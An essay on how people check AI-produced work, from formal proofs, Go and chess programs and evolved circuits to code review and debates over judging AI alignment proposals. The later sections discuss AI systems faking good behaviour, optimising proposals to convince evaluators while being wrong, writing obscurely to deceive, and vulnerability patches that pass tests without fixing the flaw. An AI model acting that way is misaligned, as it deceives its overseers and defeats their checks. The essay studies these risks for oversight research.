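In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The complaint is some evidence that they understood the proof, because reviewers who only knew that the code compiled couldn't have said whose ideas it used. It also suggests why five people could work through the proof in a few weeks, since specialists already knew some of the ideas behind it.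 People checking a plan that relied on wholly unfamiliar ideas wouldn't have that advantage.

### When the answer key was wrong

Experts have also found that an AI was right and they were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each typically taking a leading expert a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars.

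The score looked lower at first because several correct answers didn't match the experts' solutions, which contained mistakes. This fits Christiano's claim that errors are easy to confirm once something draws attention to them.

However, comparing answers can reveal only mistakes the two sides don't share. If the model and the expert had both dropped the same factor of two, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them. Yudkowsky worries that AI trained on human ratings will learn to agree with people's mistakes. But nobody had trained GPT-6 Astra on these experts' unpublished solutions, so it could not have learned their particular errors.

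The test also shows how a faulty answer key can hide an AI's progress. With three wrong solutions among 50, a perfect model would score 94%, the same as a model that made three mistakes on a perfect key. Once a model is better than the people who write the key, a low score may reflect only errors in the key.

### Hundreds of results at once

The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, and most of the others had no expert like Dana Moshkovitz ready to examine them. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, and that some had no Lean certificate. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI provided and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but said he hadn't understood any of them.

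OpenAI had handled a result from May very differently, publishing a companion paper in which Timothy Gowers, Noga Alon and other mathematicians discussed the result and how an OpenAI model had reached it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. After 80 years, the model found arrangements with more such pairs than he thought possible. Aaronson (2026) noted that readers could follow the model's path themselves in its written reasoning.

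In October, experts could not have checked all 372 results this way. If each result needed five experts for three weeks, well under the time the Yang–Mills committee had, the total would be 5,580 weeks of expert work, or more than a century for one person. Many results surely need less, but few people can judge any particular one, and those people have other work.

Readers also had no obvious person to ask about the results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI had listed no human authors on its results since May, and that a spokesperson explained that one paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, told the magazine that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for it, can answer questions and would be embarrassed by a mistake. An AI can answer questions but can't be embarrassed, and Holmes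 doubts that it can fill all of these roles.

This affects checking as well as credit. When a referee gets stuck on a human paper, she can write to the author and learn something even from a vague reply. Hexagon tries to preserve some of this by requiring a person to take responsibility for each paper. But if the contributor understands only parts of the paper, the referee may soon have a question that the contributor can't answer either.

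### Why these cases went well

The table compares the four problems that had been open for a long time.

| Problem | Years open | How people knew the result was right | What experts understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 80 | Mathematicians studied the argument | Several discussed it in print at release |
| Exponential time hypothesis | 27 | Lean proof, with the statement checked a day later | They had simpler proofs after two days |
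| Yang–Mills existence | 26 | Lean proof, then a committee of five | They could identify the earlier work behind it within five weeks |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 | Lean proof | Almost nothing after one day |

The oldest problem was among the quickest to explain, so how long a problem went unsolved is evidently a poor guide to how long people will need to understand the answer. The form of the result may matter more. Researchers could discard any part of the 3-SAT algorithm that only made it faster, and a counterexample like the one to Erdős's conjecture has to work in only one case. A proof that a whole class of problems is hard has to cover every case, so it may contain less that they can discard.

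In all four cases, checking the result was far easier than inventing it, as Christiano expects. But three of the four came with a computer-checked proof, so experts knew the result was right before they understood it and could safely spend days on a confusing paper. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) opens by assuming that the OpenAI and Anthropic proofs are correct, then discusses them. Someone who has to judge a plan for the economy can't begin that way, because she is trying to find out whether the plan is any good.

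The experts also had unusually strong reasons to check or rework the AI's work. Some had spent decades on the problem, and finding a simpler proof of a famous result helps a mathematician's career. Most plans don't attract experts who are this motivated to understand them.

As far as anyone knows, the papers that readers found obscure were obscure by accident, not written to deceive them. An adversarial proposer could write obscurely on purpose, and if its plan were in ordinary language, people would have only the confusing paper to check. Several of the experts also relied on AI to explain AI-made work to them, sometimes using models from the company that had produced the work. A misleading explanation wastes some of their time when they can check a formal proof, but without one it could determine their verdict.

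## Superhuman games and machine-made designs

A Go move or a microchip comes without a proof, but people can test it. They can find out that it works long before anyone can explain why, and sometimes no one ever explains it.

### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth line. Players had learned to avoid this because the opponent can extend along the fourth line and collect a wide strip of secure territory. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance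 that a human would make the move. AlphaGo won the game.

Professionals came to explain the move as a good trade. Lee got territory along the edge, while the new stone gave AlphaGo influence over the open centre and supported its stones elsewhere. The professionals already knew all these ideas but had misjudged how much the influence was worth.

But people can easily find reasons for a move after it has won, just as the liars in Deception Chess found reasons for bad moves. A better test of whether professionals had understood the program is whether they then played better in positions they had never seen it play.

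In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 89 games to 11, so the play that had corrected Ke Jie's ideas was itself flawed in many ways.

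### What professionals learned from the programs

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. In each position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The study scored the professional's move by comparing the two estimates. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97 out of 100.

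The average quality of human Go moves had barely changed for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's match and the arrival of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs, a move never before played after the same opening was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

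Players might only have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Replies to an opponent who had just deviated from KataGo's choice improved as well.

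This is good evidence that players learned something they could apply to new cases. However, KataGo, which judged their play, is similar to the programs they had studied with, so a player who had picked up its harmless habits would also seem to have improved. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests the programs caused the change. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while their peers who had access did.

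Human players still remained far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. Its Elo rating was 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. On that scale, the best human in history could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero taught itself chess as well as Go. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for chess ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

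When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, with 16,384 entries in the layers that Schut and colleagues searched. They treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with some that it had examined and rejected, and looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher total at every step while using as few of the numbers as possible. Suppose the list had only three numbers, with 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. Putting all the weight on the second number gives the chosen line the higher total, 5 against 3, so whatever that number measures may be part of the reason for the choice.

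Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find ideas the program had learned late in its training. Many of the candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, they gave an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero example positions for each concept, with the strong version's moves, and measured whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

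Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
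|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All the players improved, but the evidence is weaker than reported. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could have shifted the average) of 0.12. But players gain or lose whole puzzles, and any set of whole-number changes that fits those counts and that average has a standard error of at least about 0.3.

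Schut and colleagues also describe no control group, such as players who spent the middle stage on hard puzzles unrelated to AlphaZero. So the grandmasters may have learned particular concepts, or just to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think elite players are less prone to it because they already look for surprising moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six points) and still stand better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the sacrifice would lose.

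People can follow this once they see the moves. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. But Schut and colleagues concede that they can't say exactly what the puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, a person can learn to use an idea that nobody has put into words. This would help a chess player, but not a committee that had to write down its reasons for accepting a plan.

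In the 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move while thinking aloud and then chose a different one.

The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the students were among the best players in the world and were taught only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. The rest may be harder to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or the network may stop storing the familiar ideas separately once it has used them.

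### Thompson's circuit

The rules of chess don't depend on where it is played, but a machine has to work in physical conditions that its designer may not have considered. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer program design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the result.

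The task was to distinguish two tones, one repeating 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times. The output should be a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. The program could use 100 of the chip's cells, whose functions and connections software can rearrange, but it couldn't use a clock. Because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, many people thought such a circuit couldn't measure anything as slow as these tones.

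The program began with 50 random arrangements of the cells. It loaded each onto the chip, fed the chip ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the output. Then it made 50 new arrangements by keeping the best one and combining and randomly altering the more successful ones. After about 4,100 rounds the output looked perfect. This took two or three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project.

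To find out which cells mattered, he froze them one at a time and kept each one frozen if the circuit still worked. In the end he could freeze all but 32. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when they were frozen. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. His tests also missed some effects at first, because freezing any one of several cells in a corner made too little difference to detect. Freezing all of them together did noticeable harm.

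The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C temperature range the chip happened to experience during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was sometimes wrong. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. A hundred more rounds of trial and error restored perfect performance in the new position, but the best of the retrained circuits then did worse in the old one.

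Engineers who later probed the circuit could explain only part of it. Its output depends on how long the input stays high, but they could detect no activity inside the circuit during that time. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components worked.

The program had chosen the circuit because it scored well on one patch of silicon, within a narrow range of temperatures. The score didn't reward circuits for also working elsewhere. Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and use a clock so that small differences in speed don't matter. These restrictions probably make the circuit somewhat less efficient, but they also make it understandable and let engineers expect the same design to work on a million chips.

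Thompson proposed widening the test by trying every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He expected this to help but couldn't be certain, because nobody can test every combination. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages, for example, make 1,000 combinations, and ten chips each running at one temperature and voltage cover ten of them.

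### Chips that look random

In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta, an engineer at Princeton University, published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing wireless chips with AI. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the AI did in hours work that would have taken people weeks, and that it designed each chip as a whole instead of assembling it from standard parts. The results look like random patterns. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

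Physicists know the equations for the electric and magnetic fields on a chip, and a computer can use them to calculate what any pattern of metal will do, so Sengupta's team isn't in the position of the medieval householder with the plans for an air conditioner. But engineers can't explain what each part of the pattern is for, and they would need that explanation to improve the design by hand or guess which change in conditions would disrupt it.

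This hasn't deterred the people who pay for such chips. In August 2025, Princeton University announced a $10 million project, run jointly with government and industry, to automate more of this work (*Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*). A manufacturer can measure a chip's performance before selling it, and a chip that fails in use is usually easy to replace.

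### Detectors that physicists could partly explain

A gravitational-wave detector is much harder to replace. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these ripples in space in 2015, splits a laser beam at the corner of an L, sends the two halves down four-kilometre arms and compares them when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better layouts. Even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers simulated a large grid of components with hundreds of adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent, for example, has the same effect as removing it, so the program could move from one layout to another by changing the settings gradually.

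After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade, even after Krenn and colleagues tuned Voyager's settings for the same task. The best design for studying what happens just after two neutron stars collide was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect such collisions about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³).

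Most of the designs the physicists analysed shine a separate laser into each arm from its far end, instead of shining one laser into both arms from the corner. Two beams then leave the corner. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two beams, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. A mirror sends one of the beams back, so that the laser light cancels and the signals add. People who know how waves combine can follow this, though nobody on the team had thought of using it.

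Some explanations took much longer to find. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that physicists needed months to understand a design that sends light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it leaves the detector. The design seemed to rely on a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Krenn and colleagues explained several of their best designs and published all 50 as a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" for others to study. The search program also deleted components that made no difference to the result, which left the physicists with less to explain.

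All the scores come from simulations, and a search program can exploit anything that a simulation leaves out. Krenn and colleagues calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies because the search often produced "pathological solutions" when they used fewer, presumably designs that did well only at the frequencies it checked. They also had to penalise designs that would put unreasonable amounts of light through the components. They knew to add these corrections because they understood how real detectors work, whereas someone who knew only the scores might have built a useless design.

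### Plans with only one trial

If a design passes 1,000 independent trials, people can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. A design that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all (0.997^1000). For a phone or an air conditioner, this may be all anyone needs to know. But the figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

KataGo, the program used to judge moves in the study of professional play, had played millions of games against itself and was far stronger than any human. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. He built a large ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. Good human players would notice the danger. Ordinary opponents hardly ever play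 like this, so thousands more ordinary games would probably not have exposed the flaw.

If people can carry out a plan only once, they can still test a simulation, a smaller version or the separate parts, but they have to know which differences between the test and the actual plan matter. For Thompson's circuit, the differences that mattered included a few degrees of temperature and the exact position on the chip, and an engineer used to ordinary digital circuits would have had no reason to worry about either.

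One remedy is to ask for a plan built the way engineers build ordinary circuits, from parts that people understand, with strict limits on how the parts affect each other. People could then test each part separately and have some reason to trust the whole. But they would lose whatever advantage comes from ignoring those limits, as the wireless chips seem to do. Yudkowsky would expect the limits to rule out the plans that matter most.

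People have sometimes had to rely on understanding because a test was too dangerous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, and they were right. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion equal to about six million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists corrected their calculations for the next bomb, but if Bethe had been wrong about the atmosphere, the first explosion could have killed everyone.

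## Work that has no quick test: software and alignment research

The physicists who tested Castle Bravo found out within seconds that their calculations were wrong. Some software mistakes show up as quickly, by crashing the program on its first run, but others can go unnoticed for years. A method for making AI safe can also be wrong in a way that no experiment on today's AI would reveal.

### What happened to code review when output doubled

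In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

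By the end, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI alone multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The study couldn't narrow this range because part of the rise occurred among all developers at once, whether or not they used the tools.

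Reviewers couldn't keep up because the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, for every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it made 310 in the same amount of time a year later. The number that went in without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

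Developers can undo a change that causes trouble by reverting it. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that anyone was checking the code carefully.

A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices that it did harm. If a change gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong, customers may take months to complain, and a programmer will then probably repair the code instead of reverting it. AI began writing most of the company's changes only towards the end of the study, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for a few months at most. By April 2026 each developer was also making about 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many changes,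 so the share of changes reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose.

The steady rate may still mean that the automated reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, or that human review had never caught many serious flaws. The figures would look the same if undiscovered mistakes were accumulating.

Other companies have the same difficulty. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them reported no less trouble keeping up. StrongDM has abandoned human review and tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

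### Flaws that don't make a program crash

Automated tools find many bugs by running a program and checking for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, which these tools seldom detect. A logic bug occurs when software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, if an online shop accepts the same discount code twice, the website doesn't crash, but the owner loses money. A tool can't recognise this as a bug without information that the owner meant each code to work only once.

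A repair can also pass its tests and leave the flaw in place. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security holes. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the hole and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs met that standard. The models often blocked one route and missed another, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. A programmer who relied on the tests would have accepted many of these repairs. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

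Christiano's claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out has held up well in software security, but there are more reports than people have been able to check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), an Anthropic model had reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside firms had examined 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, about 91%. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119, which the company attributed to a shortage of people to check them. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that they had fixed.

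### Proofs about 123 libraries

One way around the shortage of reviewers is to have AI prove that its code is correct. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, would prefer this to human review. In *Prediction* (2025), he points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs took a few weeks, whereas verifying software this way used to take years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

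The team started from fuzz tests, which programmers already use to check whether a library crashes when given huge numbers of strange inputs. A billion successful tests can't guarantee that the next input will be harmless. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted the tests into specifications. Claude then proved that nothing would go wrong with any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The proofs are about 180 million lines long and are written for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

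According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "nothing would go wrong" means that the program finishes normally at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. It doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail any of the checks its programmers built in. This holds for programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux.

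Most of the proofs don't show that a library does its job. A library for opening photographs could return a blank picture every time and still satisfy the specification, unless one of its built-in checks forbade this. The proofs also don't cover code that the fuzz tests never reach, or a real chip that behaves differently from the model.

They are still valuable, because attackers often break into computers by making a program misuse its memory. While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. One let a carefully chosen input overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

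### What a specification costs

Wentworth doubted that formal proofs would help much with delegated work. He imagined outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large piece of code. Somebody could in principle prove that the code does what he wants and has no security holes, but he said that stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it.

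The 123 libraries don't refute him, because "doesn't crash" is a specification that suits almost any program, so nobody had to say what each library was for. In one case the team went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, follows its published standard, but engineers had written that standard in the 1990s. Theorem also avoided writing each specification by hand in an earlier project, which translated verified programs from Rocq into Lean. The original program determines what a correct translation has to do, so people could define once how to generate the specifications and then check any number of translations without further effort, according to Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*.

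Wentworth's claim is too strong for many ordinary programs, though. To specify a program that sorts a list, you only have to say that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This specification is much shorter than a fast sorting program, but it is easy to get wrong. If you forget the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Kleppmann says that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, which is true but doesn't answer Wentworth, who compared writing a specification with writing the code.

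An AI could write the specification too, but people would then have to check it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how an AI-written specification can go wrong. Researchers asked an AI model to formalise a deliberately false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the model's version even though the original statement is false.

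Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but most of their figures come from other people's research. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean code, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In another, AI models' specifications of existing software scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the software. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the program Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, it returned roughly the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to what Etcd does.

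A person who can read a specification, which is usually shorter than the proof, can catch mistakes like these. But she has to make choices that a proof checker can't make for her. For a queue that several programs use at once, Tolmach and Klaus list questions such as whether items must come out in the order they went in and whether the computer can run out of memory. An engineer knows to ask these questions because queues have failed in these ways before.

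### Judging a proposal for making AI safe

Nobody has a quick test, like fuzzing for software, for whether a method will keep a superhuman AI honest. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike's plan to have an AI help with this research requires people to evaluate the AI's proposals, and he argued that they need to be able to. If evaluating a proposal is no easier than inventing it, people who invent a good one themselves will struggle to convince anyone else to use it.

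Others replied that people judge human proposals partly by how much they trust whoever made them. A colleague may make honest mistakes, but she probably hasn't searched for a proposal that looks safe and isn't. An AI trained to win approval may have done something close to that.

Leike distinguished two claims about evaluation. The strong one is that people can accept good proposals without ever accepting a bad one. Rejecting many good ones by mistake would be acceptable because the AI can always write more, though each extra proposal is another chance for a bad one to get through. He thought this claim was probably false, but wasn't certain it would fail for the first AI systems able to do useful research. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them with the same assistants. He was generally optimistic that this would be enough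 to supervise superhuman research.

Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that an evaluator would regard as good alignment proposals, only a small fraction really are good, because being good is an additional and complicated requirement. An AI searching for a document that convinces the evaluator will therefore almost certainly find one that is convincing but wrong.

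Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 good proposals, and perhaps 2^300 proposals would pass the brief checks that developers use in training. If Christiano studied each one for a month, 2^200 might still convince him. If he studied each for five years, 2^150 might. Even then, about 10^15 bad proposals would convince him for every good one.

Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that almost everything a human researcher wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The argument also leads to the same conclusion for any evaluator who isn't nearly perfect, and he took this as a sign that it leaves out what matters.

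He is right that the count alone proves little. Possible maps of Paris that look convincing but are wrong vastly outnumber accurate ones, yet most maps people make of Paris are accurate because mapmakers look at the city. Whether to trust a proposal depends on how the proposer arrived at it. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that a person who writes a proposal can trust her own thinking as well as the result. But he thought an AI's thinking would probably be so unlike ours that it would find it easier to invent a human-looking chain of reasoning than to actually reason that way.

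Christiano also thought that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to become easier quite quickly in a long evaluation with well-informed critics pointing out holes.

### Not knowing what to look for

One reader compared alignment with cryptography, where experts have had decades to learn what a bad proposal looks like. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, is widely considered secure, though experts still have no proof that it is. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as discovering the attacks that a good cipher must resist. If so, learning how to check a cipher was the hard part, and inventing a good one was comparatively easy after that.

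An earlier cipher, DES, shows how hard it is to check a design before people have learned how. IBM designed DES in the 1970s, and it became an American government standard in 1977. It scrambles data using eight published tables of numbers. The National Security Agency had been involved in the design, and nobody explained how the designers had chosen the tables, so some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack called differential cryptanalysis, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later confirmed that the designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. For more than a decade, outside cryptographers had the complete design but couldn't tell whether the tables had been chosen to strengthen the cipher or to sabotage it.

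This illustrates Wentworth's point about not knowing what to look for, even in a field with exact definitions and able experts. It also fits Christiano's view that recognising an attack is easier than devising one, since other cryptographers could follow Biham and Shamir's attack once it was published. He argued that with plenty of cheap AI labour, people could find such attacks and look for better designs much sooner. The reader replied that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better comparison.

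Waiting to see how things turn out may not help either. Wentworth imagined 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that can launch only once and works only if every part does. If the launch fails, the worker who built the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly. Finding out which part failed would be a large project of its own. A researcher who contributes one of 100 safety measures to a new AI would be in a similar position.

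### Yudkowsky's essay contest

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer asked when developers could hand safety research over to AI systems and step aside. Yudkowsky asked him how humans could justifiably trust an AI to report good arguments about alignment if they can't tell which ones are good. He wanted a short answer based on a simple principle, without a large diagram where the mistake would be hard to spot.

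His example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk. Suppose it holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, and its judges always give the prize to essays arguing that AI is less dangerous than the foundation believes. How could it use those judges' approvals and rejections to train an AI with better views than its own?

Clymer expected AI systems to get most of their abilities from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, followed by a little training on tasks that are hard to check. He thought people could then trust an AI if it wasn't seriously faking its good behaviour, looked very competent and safe, and seemed likely to stay that way without supervision. Developers would watch whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people would, so they wouldn't have to judge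 its conclusions about alignment. If it does, letting it think for a long time should turn out about as well as letting people do the same.

This answer is better than it may seem, because people can test how an AI revises its conclusions on questions that have since been settled. For example, they could train one only on physics published by 1900, then show it the experiments of the next 20 years in order and see when it rejects Newton's laws. A judge with mistaken views about AI could still grade that test correctly.

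But the test would be about physics. To know whether the AI reasons equally well about alignment, the foundation would have to rely on judges who regard a reassuring conclusion as a sign of good sense. Another participant asked Clymer why good performance on tasks with known answers should carry over to tasks without them. Clymer's proposal also depends on his first condition, that the AI isn't faking, and an AI that was faking would try to look reasonable too. The proposal leaves people with fewer things to judge for themselves, but the ones that remain are among the hardest.

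They also argued about whether AI systems could divide long thinking into shorter pieces. Clymer had illustrated how safety might survive many handovers by imagining a simulated researcher who thinks for three months, with many copies combined to get the result of six months' thought. The other participant replied that some work has to happen in order, and that safe parts don't always make a safe whole. Clymer agreed that the scheme was inefficient and said he didn't expect anyone to use it.

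### Experiments and conceptual work

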